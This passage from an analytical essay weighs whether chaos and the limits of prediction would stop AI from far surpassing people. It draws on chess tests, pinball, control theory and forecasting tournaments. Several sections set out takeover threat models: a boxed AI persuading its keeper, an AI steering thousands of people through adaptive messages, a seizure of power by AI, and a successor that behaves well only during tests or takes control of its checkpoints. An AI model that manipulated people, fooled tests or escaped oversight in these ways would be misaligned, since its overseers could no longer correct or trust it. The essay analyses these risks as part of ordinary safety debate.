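The limits on accuracy and speed don't make improvement hard today either. No car can travel faster than light, but that isn't why faster cars are hard to build. Recalcitrance becomes infinite only at the limit, and Benthall's model doesn't show how far away the limit is.

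His treatment of the prior is correct within the model but can mislead about practice. Researchers in effect change an AI's prior whenever they change its design, since a different design favours different patterns in the same data. The gains can be very large. For example, AI weather models need only a tiny fraction of the data one would expect based on an earlier calculation. Researchers may have learned from earlier experience which designs work, in which case that knowledge also came from data. But an AI designing its successor could use that experience too.

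Sometimes an AI can also produce its own data. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess using only the rules and millions of games against itself. Data is unlikely to be the limiting factor when an AI can try things quickly and easily and tell clearly whether they worked. But self-play cannot reveal the side effects of a new drug.

### A test with a chess program

Guinn makes the boldest version of the argument in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*. He defines greater intelligence as a greater ability to predict the future and choose actions accordingly, and concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better at this than people. His reasons are chaos and the number of possibilities a planner must consider. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions to examine by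 about 35.

To measure the effect, Guinn had Stockfish, a leading chess program, play itself 100 times and stop each game after 20 moves, which gave him 100 different positions. Stockfish then searched repeatedly for the best next move in each one, and each search could examine twice as many board positions as the one before. Guinn compared its choices with a "gold standard", the three best moves Stockfish found when it could examine 2³⁴ positions, or about 17 billion. That search took about four hours.

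Searching deeper made Stockfish match the gold standard much more often at first, but the gains soon shrank. Stockfish was as likely to choose one of the best moves after examining 2²³ positions (about 8 million) as after examining 2³⁰ (about a billion). Beyond about 2¹⁹ positions, each doubling changed its choice only 5 percent of the time.

These results measure how often deeper search changes a player's move, not how often the player wins, so deeper search could still be valuable. If each side makes 40 moves in a game, a 5 percent chance of changing each move means an average of two changed moves per game, and one good move can decide a game. According to Guinn's paper, a player who makes a better move than the opponent 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70 percent of their games.

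Small advantages also compound. Each player in a series might beat the one before it 60 percent of the time. If the odds multiply from one player to the next, as they do in the Elo rating system for chess, the eleventh would beat the first about 98 percent of the time. Draws make the real gains smaller among the strongest programs, but the winning rate can still change a lot while most moves stay the same.

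The test could easily have missed real improvements, too. Guinn counted any of the top three moves as correct, so switching from the third-best move to the best one didn't change the score. With only 100 positions, a gain of two or three percentage points would also be hard to tell from luck.

Even if returns level off where Guinn's test suggests, that point is far above human ability. His computer took about seven seconds to examine 2²³ positions. No human player has a realistic chance against a modern version of Stockfish given seven seconds a move.

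Examining more positions is also only one way to get better at chess. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. Its advantage came from better judgement about which positions were worth examining. A test that only varies how many positions Stockfish examines can't measure the effect of better judgement.

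### Do neural networks stop improving?

Guinn acknowledges AlphaZero's victory, but argues that neural networks have limits of their own. His paper includes a typical learning curve, in which a network improves quickly at first, then slowly, and then not at all, however long it trains. It also cites research on image recognition in which adding layers to a network brought smaller and smaller gains. Guinn takes this as evidence that neural networks may not keep improving much even if computing power grows exponentially.

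A network of fixed size, learning from a fixed set of data, does tend to level off. But researchers have since learned to increase network size, data and computing power together. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did this with language models, which learn by predicting the next word in a text. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut a standard measure of prediction error by about a tenth, and they saw no sign of a plateau across many orders of magnitude.

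Guinn was right that returns diminish, since ten times the computing power brought an improvement of only a tenth. But modest gains in predicting text came with large gains in what the models could do. The best language models of 2019 struggled to keep a story coherent for more than a few paragraphs. By 2026, larger models with additional kinds of training were doing a growing share of AI research.

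This is evidence against inferring limited achievement from limited prediction. Prediction error can fall slowly while usefulness rises quickly, because the last small improvements may be the ones that matter. A model that gets 99 percent of the steps in a program right will usually fail at a task with 500 steps, while one that gets 99.9 percent right will succeed about 60 percent of the time. The trend that Kaplan and colleagues found can't continue forever, because even a perfect reader couldn't predict everything people write. But this limit, again, is no reason to think that AI must stop near the human level.

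### How far are people from the limits?

Sotala replies to Anderson and Lawrence that even if prediction has limits, people may not be close to them, and that such limits don't mean AI must take a long time to get from below human level to above it. Even if the limit is low, AI might still reach it overnight. This reply also applies to the other versions of the argument.

Sotala accepts that intelligence is a kind of prediction, specifically the ability to learn from few observations which actions will best serve one's goals. This is often possible even when nobody can forecast events in detail. In one of Sotala's examples, from the psychologist Gary Klein, a fire lieutenant's crew were spraying water on a kitchen fire when he sensed that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Moments later the floor collapsed. The lieutenant hadn't foreseen the collapse, and didn't know that the house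 had a basement, where the fire was burning. But the room was too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire, and the water was having little effect.

The lieutenant's skill was recognizing what kind of situation he was in, and a limit on how far ahead exact forecasts can reach does not limit that skill. Sotala also cites a paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that gives poker and warfare as examples of highly uncertain activities in which the best moves still reliably improve the chance of success. A poker player cannot predict the next card, but over many hands a good player will take money from a poor one.

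It is less clear how much these considerations show, since it is much easier to show that a limit doesn't rule out a fast takeoff than to show that one is likely. Sotala's 2016 preprint concluded that the limits of prediction hardly constrain what AI could achieve, and that AI systems might plausibly become dominant within days or weeks. The abstract of the revised paper omits both claims and concludes only that AI could still substantially improve on human intelligence, which the evidence supports better.

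One objection to the argument from chaos is that it would also rule out human planning, and this objection extends to human achievement in general. If unpredictability made extra intelligence nearly useless, people should have gained little from being cleverer than chimpanzees. Yet people have cured diseases and landed on the Moon. They did so without forecasting chaotic systems far ahead, so intelligence must be useful in other ways.

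A critic could answer that extra intelligence helped people a great deal until they had found most of the regularities worth finding, and that little is left for a machine to discover. This would be consistent with both human success and a low limit on what more intelligence could add. But the mathematics of chaos can't establish that little remains undiscovered, and continuing progress in science counts against it, unless that progress is about to end.

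Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits a superintelligence, but they also find it suspicious to assume that human intelligence is close to the maximum. To show how much room there might be above human intelligence, a LessWrong commenter on their essay described an AI that could do whatever 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people could do by working together at 100 times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies. Such an AI would not be omniscient, and it might predict next month's weather no better than a good forecasting centre, but it would still be vastly more capable than humanity.

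Some sceptics believe for other reasons that people are already near the upper limit of intelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the physicist David Deutsch's view that human minds are already universal reasoners, so computers could at best speed up the experiments needed to test theories. But even if a mind can understand something in principle, doing so may take more time and memory than it has. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of an ant that might eventually work out human civilization if it had billions of years to live and galaxies full of notebooks, which real ants don't have.

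### Is improving AI a forecasting task?

Limits on prediction can stall the self-improvement loop only if they limit the work of building better AI. Much of that work does not involve forecasting a chaotic system. A mathematical proof is valid if each step follows from the ones before, and it does not rely on measurements whose small errors could grow and spoil the result. Mathematicians do have to guess which approach to try, but a wrong guess only wastes time. Programmers can run their code and see whether it passes its tests. AI research takes place largely inside computers, which engineers have designed so that small disturbances do not grow.

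Training a neural network involves chance because it usually starts from random numbers. Two networks with the same design and data can end up with very different numbers inside them, but their overall performance is usually similar, and researchers care mainly about that. This is a little like forecasting the climate, where only the averages matter.

Mathematics and programming are hard because there are so many possibilities to search, so the other half of Guinn's argument still applies. *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out a similar argument from computational complexity, the study of how quickly problems get harder as they grow. If the important problems get exponentially harder with size, the best AI can solve only slightly larger ones than people can. Its rewards would then be only slightly greater, and the long-term consequences would be small.

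One weakness of this argument is that the theory often describes the hardest cases and exact solutions, while practical work usually needs neither. For example, the travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. No known method is fast enough to guarantee the best route for every long list. Yet by 2007, someone had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible one. For most purposes, a shorter route would make almost no difference.

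The theory also leaves out differences in speed. Two programs can face the same steep rise in difficulty while one runs thousands of times faster because it uses better code or specialized chips. A slightly better answer can also bring a much larger reward. The company with the best product may win most of the market, and an AI that improves its own design benefits from the improvement in everything it does afterward.

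Research on human expertise suggests a more useful way to judge which tasks benefit from greater skill. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which experts such as mathematicians, physicists, chess masters and weather forecasters perform well, while intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and parole officers perform badly. Shanteau thought that feedback explained much of the difference. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon learns whether it was right, while an intelligence analyst may face a new kind of problem each time and never find out whether the analysis was right.

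The list gives the sceptics some support, since skill does seem to help less in unpredictable subjects. Sotala cites a large review of earlier studies, which found that practice contributes more to performance in more predictable activities. But weather forecasters are among the experts who perform well, even though weather is the best-known chaotic system. Skill can still make a large difference to predictions over a short horizon, and quick feedback makes that skill easier to learn.

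Much of the work of improving AI resembles the professions in which experts do well. An engineer who makes a training program faster can measure the gain the same day. The faster progress METR found at Anthropic was on well-defined tasks like this. At least on these tasks, limits on prediction have not stopped AI from helping to build the next generation.

Choosing which research direction to pursue is harder, because the results may not be clear for months and may depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. A researcher making that choice is more like an intelligence analyst. If such choices matter more as AI takes over the well-defined work, recalcitrance could rise, and a more intelligent system might gain more from getting results sooner than from trying to predict them.

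## Can an agent control what it cannot predict?

An agent that quickly sees the results of its actions can correct its mistakes instead of foreseeing them. The main issue in an exchange about pinball was how far correction can replace prediction.

### The exchange over pinball

*You can't predict a game of pinball* shows that nobody can predict the path of an idealized ball for more than about 12 bounces. Heninger infers that chaos limits skill, because a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently. But he also writes that professionals score most of their points by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. They keep the ball away from the parts of the table where it would bounce chaotically.

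In a reply to the essay on LessWrong, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that this description refutes the inference. The calculation is about a ball that nobody touches after launch, while skill at pinball consists of hitting the ball at the right moments. Branwen pointed out that Heninger would have drawn the same conclusion if the limit had been 120 bounces or 1,200, so the number cannot support it. According to Branwen, the only limits on a good player's score on some machines are the largest number the software can store and the player's need for sleep.

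Heninger and Branwen agree about the physics and about what professionals do, but Heninger sees avoiding chaos as a way of living with the limit that chaos imposes, while Branwen sees it as skill. Branwen's view is more useful for judging what an AI could achieve, because an agent doesn't need an impressive forecast if it can get the same result without one. But Heninger is right about the game he defined, in which the player acts only once, at launch, and so can rely only on prediction.

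Suppose the player also had a camera and some way to nudge the ball between bounces. If errors grow exactly fivefold per bounce and the camera locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, the ball will be at most half a millimetre off course at the next disk. A nudge of up to half a millimetre then puts it back on course to within a tenth of a millimetre. By repeating this after every bounce, the player could keep the ball on course without being able to predict where an untouched ball would be after 12 bounces.

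Branwen also argued that an agent may not need to understand the chaotic parts of its world. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. Behind one is an environment too chaotic to predict even a single step ahead, and behind the other is the largest reward available. The agent can learn to choose the second door every time without learning anything about what is behind the first. So an agent's power doesn't always depend on how predictable its environment is. The example doesn't show how often real problems let an agent avoid the chaotic parts.

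*Hacking Pinball High Scores* lists dozens of ways to get a record score without playing well, such as steering a magnetic ball from outside the machine, reprogramming the scoreboard or paying a professional to play. Many are fraud, and some would probably fail, but the chaotic motion of the ball does not prevent any of them.

### Control of chaos

In 1988 the physicist Freeman Dyson wrote that chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable, because a small push only turns one chaotic motion into another. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) later showed that small, well-timed pushes can turn chaos into regular motion.

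A chaotic system typically has many regular cycles within its irregular motion. If it started exactly on one of these cycles, it would follow it forever, but the cycles are unstable, so the slightest error pushes the system away. Because the system repeatedly passes close to each cycle, the controller can wait until it is near the desired one, then make small adjustments to keep it there.

The multiplication rule described earlier shows how this works. If x is the current number and r is the constant, then

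next x = r × x × (1 − x)

When r is 3.9, the rule gives chaotic results, but it maps one value, 1 − 1/r (about 0.7436), to itself. Near this fixed point the rule has a slope of 2 − r, or −1.9, so each step nearly doubles any deviation and reverses its direction. If x starts 0.005 too high, it will be nearly 0.01 too low after one step and about 0.13 away after five.

Now suppose that a controller can change r slightly at each step. Near the fixed point, raising r by an amount δ raises the next value of x by about 0.19δ, because 0.7436 × (1 − 0.7436) is about 0.19. To cancel the deviation, the controller needs

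−1.9 × 0.005 + 0.19 × δ = 0

which gives δ = 0.05. Raising r from 3.9 to 3.95 for a single step brings x to within about 0.0002 of the fixed point. The next correction is only about 0.002, and after that the controller just has to cancel whatever noise comes in.

This controller never predicts more than one step ahead, and it can work with measurements accurate to about a thousandth. Forecasting the uncontrolled number 50 steps ahead would require a starting value accurate to about a dozen decimal places.

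However, a controller limited to small corrections has to wait until the system comes close to the fixed point. If it can change r by at most 0.05, it can act only when x is within about 0.005 of that point, which may take a hundred steps or so. Halving the largest possible correction roughly doubles the wait. Ott and colleagues list both this delay and noise among the important practical issues. A large enough jolt of noise can knock the system out of range, and the controller then has to wait again.

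The method doesn't require equations for the system, because the controller can learn what it needs by watching the system. Later in 1990, experimenters applied it to a metal ribbon that swayed chaotically in a changing magnetic field, and switched the ribbon between two regular motions at will. But the ribbon could already perform both motions, and making a system do something it can't already do usually takes stronger pushes.

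### How much a controller needs to know

Around 2000, several groups of control engineers proved what is now called the data-rate theorem. In the simplest case, errors in a single quantity grow by a factor *a* at each step, and a controller can keep the error within bounds only if it receives, on average, more than log₂(*a*) bits of information per step.

To see why, suppose that the controller knows the quantity only to within a range of width w. One step later, the range has grown to a × w. A message of R bits can tell the controller which of 2^R equal parts of that range contains the true value, so the remaining uncertainty is

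a × w / 2^R

The controller can then push the quantity back towards its target, but this moves the whole range without narrowing it. The uncertainty therefore shrinks over time only if 2^R is greater than a.

For pinball, with a growth factor of 5, the threshold is log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits per bounce. Two bits can distinguish only four parts of the range, so the uncertainty grows by a quarter at every bounce until the controller loses the ball. Three bits per bounce are more than enough, and seven bits over three bounces would barely suffice, because 2⁷ is 128 and 5³ is 125. Holding x near 0.7436 takes only about 0.93 bits per step, so in an ideal case the controller would only need to know which half of its range x was in at each step.

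A forecaster needs the same information, but needs all of it at the start. Predicting 12 bounces takes 12 × 2.3, or about 28 bits of precision in the first measurement, because the error grows 244-millionfold. Predicting a million bounces would take more than two million bits, which no physical measurement could supply. A controller could keep the ball in play for a million bounces with an ordinary camera, because it gets its information a little at a time.

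The theorem also implies that if information arrives too slowly, the controller will fail no matter how intelligent it is. The required information rate adds up across all the independent ways errors can grow. Pinball has very few of these, but the atmosphere has an enormous number, which is one reason nobody can steer the weather with a few sensors.

Information must also arrive in time. If a controller measures a system to within d₀ and takes a time τ to respond, the error will have grown to d₀ × e^(λτ) before the correction takes effect. If Δ is the largest error that the controller can still correct, then control requires

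τ < (1/λ) × ln(Δ/d₀)

The right-hand side is the formula for the prediction horizon, with a new meaning for Δ. A controller only needs to predict the system as far ahead as its own reaction time.

This formula supports Branwen's argument that speed, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. It also shows that speed is especially valuable. If a controller can correct errors 100 times as large as its measurement error, halving its reaction time would help as much as making its corrections 100 times stronger.

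### Pendulums, plasma and planning

Sometimes a controller doesn't need any information. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over at the slightest touch, but it will stay up if its pivot shakes up and down fast enough. The physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained this in 1951. The condition is

A²ω² > 2gl

where A is how far the pivot moves in each direction, ω is the angular frequency of the shaking, g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length of the pendulum. If the pendulum is 20 centimetres long and the pivot moves 1 centimetre each way, about 32 shakes per second are enough. Nobody has to measure the pendulum or calculate a correction.

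An ordinary upside-down pendulum is unstable, not chaotic. But *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* notes that rapid vibration can also hold up a double pendulum, which is a standard example of chaos. The data-rate theorem doesn't rule this out, because the vibration changes the system so that small errors near the upright position stop growing. Someone who can act on a system may be able to change its Lyapunov exponent, which a forecaster who only watches the system has to take as given.

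A harder case is the tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a gas so hot that electrons separate from their atoms. Many tokamaks stretch the plasma vertically to improve its performance, but this also makes it prone to drift up or down and hit the wall within milliseconds. To prevent this, control systems measure the plasma and adjust the magnets thousands of times per second. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used a neural network to do this, setting the magnet voltages 10,000 times per second.

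Branwen uses tokamaks to show that fast controllers can manage an unstable system without being very intelligent. These controllers do manage the plasma's overall position and shape. But turbulence inside the plasma still carries heat outwards, and sometimes the plasma collapses so suddenly that it damages the machine. Fusion researchers work hard to forecast these collapses, because a correction that starts after one has begun usually comes too late.

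The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen used a 2021 model, which Branwen cites, to compare the value of accurate forecasts of the near and distant future. In the model, a decision-maker tries to keep up with a changing environment and incurs losses both from being poorly adapted to it and from each adjustment. Millner and Heyen found that short-range accuracy can matter much more than long-range accuracy, even when adjustments cause large losses and the decision-maker cares a great deal about the distant future.

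This makes sense because a forecast for ten years from now is useful today only if it changes what someone should do today. Otherwise they can wait for a better forecast. A farmer who sows a new crop every spring mainly needs to know about the coming summer, but one planting an orchard has to think about the next thirty years. The model therefore supports the case for correction when people can adjust as they go, but it is much less informative about decisions they can't undo.

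### When correction fails

Delays make control harder when errors grow exponentially. If the pinball machine's camera took three bounces to report the ball's position, an error of a tenth of a millimetre would grow to more than a centimetre before the machine could respond. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, handled such delays by calculating each correction one or more cycles before the system needed it. Their method worked in simulations of a simple chaotic system. But it makes control depend on prediction again, and each extra cycle of delay increases the effect of measurement errors.

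The boxed AI gets no feedback after its one sentence to its keeper, so AI Impacts is right that it couldn't plan the chain of events that follows. But an AI that exchanged messages with thousands of people could see how each responded and choose its next message accordingly, so it wouldn't need to plan the whole chain in advance. Chaos is therefore a much better argument against the boxed AI's plan than against a takeover by an AI in constant contact with the world.

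An agent may also lack the means to act on what it knows. Chaos magnifies small pushes, but an agent can steer the weather with them only if its measurement errors are even smaller than the pushes. Branwen reasons that if a butterfly could cause a hurricane by flapping its wings, another butterfly could stop one. The second butterfly would have to know when and where to flap, though. The effects of its flap and of its measurement errors would grow at about the same rate, so if the flap were smaller than the errors, nobody could tell in advance whether it would prevent a hurricane or cause one.

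Branwen suggests that a system that is very sensitive at some points must be very insensitive at others, so a controller can concentrate on the sensitive ones. Many systems are like this, but not all. For example, one chaotic rule doubles a number and drops the whole-number part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. This rule doubles small errors at every value, so it has no insensitive points where a controller could do less.

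An agent that can't control a storm may still be able to control the damage. Branwen's example is a government that changes tax and insurance rules decades in advance so that fewer people live on exposed coasts. The government needs to know that hurricanes will keep hitting those coasts, which the climate record already shows, but it doesn't need to know when the next one will arrive.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) argues that to control a chaotic system, a controller must be able to make the same kind of changes as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and must make them before the errors grow too large. A controller might not be able to meet either condition for a human brain. During an epileptic seizure, the clearest example of chaos in the brain as a whole, uncertainty about the brain's electrical activity doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. If the brain also amplifies disturbances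 from the scale of individual atoms, a controller would need to make atom-sized corrections inside someone's head. AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely control a human brain.

Manipulating people requires much less than complete control. An advertiser doesn't know what a particular reader will be thinking at noon tomorrow, but an advertisement that persuades 3 percent of a million readers to buy a product will produce 30,000 buyers. AI Impacts suggests testing how far one mind can control another by looking at the most effective brainwashing by people. It had not done this, and the result would show only what human manipulators can do.

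Correction is also of little use to an agent that gets only one attempt. If a controller using the method of Ott and colleagues misses its chance, it can wait for the system to return. But if an AI tried to seize power and failed, its operators might shut it down for good. It could practise parts of the plan beforehand, perhaps in a simulation, but it couldn't be sure people would react the same way in reality. The developers of a dangerous AI would have the same problem if they couldn't recall it after release.

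Opponents create a different difficulty because they change their behaviour when they notice what an agent is doing. They can hide information, cut off communication or act at random. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random breaks even in the long run against any opponent, however intelligent, who must choose at the same moment.

A laboratory at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand that wins at rock-paper-scissors without predicting its opponent's choice. A high-speed camera sees which shape the person's hand is starting to form, and the robot forms the winning shape so quickly that the two seem to move together. Choosing at random doesn't help the person, because the robot reacts to the choice as it is being made. The person could respond by hiding their hand until the last moment or by bringing a robot of their own. The outcome would then depend largely on whose feedback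 is faster, and an AI would have a large speed advantage over people but not necessarily over other AI systems.

### Engineering chaos away

Heninger and Johnson allow for more control without prediction than the pinball essay suggests. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, they write that intelligence becomes much less useful, but not useless, when an agent can't make better predictions. On a companion page, AI Impacts concedes that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos from a system or make it irrelevant to what people care about, and in some circumstances can even choose which pattern of chaotic motion will occur. So only some chaotic systems are truly unpredictable, and identifying them means checking each system for ways to control the chaos or get around it.

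People already design many systems to avoid chaos. Rails keep a train from wandering off course. Road planners try to prevent the stop-and-go waves that form in heavy traffic. Fluids are harder to manage because no track can fully constrain their motion, but engineers still usually try to keep the flow smooth.

AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent planner would tend to reduce chaos, because plans and designs are easier to make in a predictable world. It describes this as a possible example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will often pursue the same intermediate aims. If so, the limits that chaos places on AI are less reassuring, because they would give a powerful AI a motive to make its surroundings more predictable, including the people in them.

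Simplifying the world can go wrong, however. AI Impacts cites the political scientist James C. Scott, who observed that planned forests, farms and cities tend to be less complex than unplanned ones. One of his main examples is the German foresters who replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree. The first generation grew well, but later ones did much worse because the foresters had cleared away things the trees depended on. They had made the forest easier to measure without understanding how it worked, and they took most of a century to discover their mistake.

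### Steering self-improvement

An AI building its own successor is in a good position to use feedback control. It can save a copy of the current system, known as a checkpoint, then make a change and measure the result with tests. If the new version is worse, the AI can correct the mistake by returning to the checkpoint and trying something else.

Rollback works especially well on computers because, as AI Impacts points out, the same code run from the same starting state produces the same result. Returning to a checkpoint therefore removes a mistake completely, whereas nobody can return the atmosphere to an earlier state. Rollback also requires less understanding than most kinds of correction, because the agent has to notice that something went wrong but doesn't have to know why.

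AI developers already correct training problems they can't predict. When Google trained its language model PaLM in 2022, the model's prediction error shot up on about 20 occasions, at irregular intervals. The engineers couldn't foresee these spikes. Each time, they went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the spike, skipped a few hundred batches of data and carried on. The same batches caused no spike when the engineers trained on them from a different checkpoint, so the data alone did not cause the spikes.

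But the engineers saw each spike almost immediately, on a measure they were tracking. An AI's aims are much harder to measure than its prediction error, and a flaw in them might not show up until months after the system went into use. A successor that could recognize a test might behave well only during the test, which would make it an adaptive opponent. Rollback would fail if the successor had spread beyond its developers' reach or gained control of the checkpoints.

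Tests also have to provide enough information. A pass-or-fail test provides at most one bit. In the simple setting of the data-rate theorem, one bit per generation cannot keep an error bounded if the error more than doubles each generation, even if the test is perfectly reliable. More detailed tests could limit faster-growing errors, but only if they measured the right thing. Nobody yet knows whether errors in an AI's aims would grow from one generation to the next, or how quickly.

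## How close are people and AI systems to the limits of forecasting?

An agent that gets only one attempt, or learns the result too late to correct a mistake, has to rely on forecasts. A greater intelligence would have a large advantage in such cases only if people miss a lot that could be foreseen. The mathematics of chaos can't settle this for elections, wars or company profits, because nobody has reliable equations for them. Forecasting tournaments provide more direct evidence. Many people or AI systems answer the same questions, and the organizers later check who came closest.

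### Scoring a forecast

Many tournaments use the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain, and so a 20 percent chance of no rain. If it rains, the score is

(0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08

If it stays dry, the score is 1.28. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 2, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.5. Some tournaments count only one of the two squares, which halves every score.

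Even an ideal forecaster can't expect to score 0. Let p be the true chance of an event, given all the information available beforehand, and let f be the forecast. The average score is then

2(f − p)² + 2p(1 − p)

The first part is the forecaster's error, which enough skill would reduce to zero. The second part is irreducible and equals 0.5 for a coin toss. No forecaster, however intelligent, can do better than that without learning more about the toss.

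If people are near the limit, the irreducible part makes up most of a good forecaster's score. We can't tell from one forecaster's score whether it does, because nobody can observe p. But if someone else consistently does better on the same questions, the first forecaster's extra error must have been avoidable.

### The Good Judgment Project

The best-known evidence about human forecasters comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, held from 2011 to 2015. Participants estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch, or Robert Mugabe losing the presidency of Zimbabwe, before a given date. The Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped lead, won. There were about 3,000 forecasters, according to an article from the Society of Actuaries (2015). In 2012 the researchers put the top 2 percent, whom they called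 superforecasters, into five teams of 12, according to an account preserved on Longterm Wiki.

Sotala uses the project to show how much better mental simulation can get. In the first year, he reports, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other participants. A forecaster who was about 75 percent sure of every answer, and right 75 percent of the time, would score 0.37. Raising both figures to 85 percent would bring the score to about 0.25.

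Luck probably explains part of that gap, since the researchers picked superforecasters for having done well. But about 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to Longterm Wiki, which would not have happened through luck alone. Although most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects, they also outperformed professional intelligence analysts who could see classified information. So on these questions, skill in using information mattered more than access to extra information. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by AI Impacts, lists IQ test scores, time spent deliberating and open-mindedness among the traits associated with accuracy.

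Over the four years, superforecasters predicting outcomes 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants predicting 100 days ahead. In *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021), Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, compared superforecasters with users of its public website. The public users' average error 30 days before the outcome was larger than the superforecasters' error at any point up to 300 days before it. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result.

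If exponentially growing errors had been the main obstacle, tripling the forecast horizon would have required an enormous gain in precision. In Heninger's pinball game, a player a million times as precise could predict less than four times as many bounces. The superforecasters had no such advantage and were mostly reading the same news as everyone else, so chaos was not the main limit on the other participants' forecasts at 100 days.

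The result may not carry over to other subjects. As AI Impacts points out, information about the weather loses its value in days, while information about the climate stays useful for decades. The result also shows only that most participants were well short of the limit, and the superforecasters might have been close to it.

### Does intelligence matter less over longer horizons?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argued that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans reach further ahead. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, where others can judge the work on its merits soon after it is finished. But nobody can assess the strategy of a company or a country with confidence until it has played out.

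They describe three ranges of difficulty. Some questions are so easy that a rule of thumb is enough. Further ahead, skill and computing power bring large gains. Beyond that, the world becomes so unpredictable that even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule, much as a weather model eventually does no better than the climate record. Tetlock similarly advises forecasters to concentrate on the "Goldilocks zone" in the middle, where effort helps most.

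To apply this to an AI takeover, Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. If strategy lies mostly beyond the point where more intelligence helps, the all-AI firm has little advantage. A scheming AI would likewise have little advantage over people with capable AI tools.

Their main evidence about people comes from tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. The table gives the average results for several occupations, in standard deviations above the mean for all the men tested.

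| Occupation | Average cognitive score |
|---|---|
| Medical doctors | +1.2 |
| Economists | +1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 |
| Political scientists | +0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 |
| Mayors | +0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | +0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | +0.4 |

Barak and Edelman reason that if the skill these tests measure were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the mean. Executives of the largest firms earned three times as much as doctors, so the firms could presumably have hired smarter people if doing so had benefited them.

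Another explanation, from AI Impacts, is that companies may want charisma as well as intelligence, and few people have an extreme amount of both. The average executive would then be less intelligent than the average doctor even if intelligence were very useful in both jobs. AI Impacts also objects that simple rules for an unpredictable world may be hard to find. Each extra bit of intelligence may help less than the last, but it can still take a lot of intelligence to discover the best rule and learn when to apply it.

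The Swedish numbers don't fit the theory very well either. Barak and Edelman count a decision as longer-range if it involves more people, as well as more time. Of the three groups of executives, those at large firms have the longest-range jobs by that standard, yet they have the highest scores and almost match the lawyers. Also, a mathematician or scientist may work towards a distant goal for decades, as one commenter on the essay pointed out, while many executives think mainly about the next quarter.

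The idea of a useful range is more convincing than the Swedish evidence for it. Some questions are too remote for skill to matter. But the superforecasters kept their lead over the public up to 300 days ahead, so the useful range for questions like theirs is at least ten months.

The argument also gives little reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at the kind of work that would drive one, such as writing better code and designing better chips. They doubt runaway self-improvement for a different reason. If an AI needs more hardware to get smarter, they argue, it can't do so by rewriting its own software.

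### A prediction about AI forecasters

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that machines outclass people at chess because chess rewards speed, which matters much less in most real work. They wrote that many other tasks have a high irreducible error and that people are already close to it, a claim that forecasting tournaments can test.

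They named forecasting as one such task. They predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They admitted that the prediction about forecasting was hard to make precise, because people have well-known minor weaknesses, such as poor calibration, and it isn't obvious how much of an AI's lead should be discounted because of them.

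In a podcast quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of the comparison uses dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half uses questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites. These questions more often concern one-off events and call for judgement. ForecastBench uses the halved version of the Brier score and adjusts it for the difficulty of the questions.

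In late 2025, superforecasters led the best AI system by 0.017 points. The best AI score had improved by 0.015 points over the previous year, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026, give or take about a year.

AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions sooner, in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above them on market questions, which no identified system had done before. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, chance would produce a gap like the one observed about 41 percent of the time.

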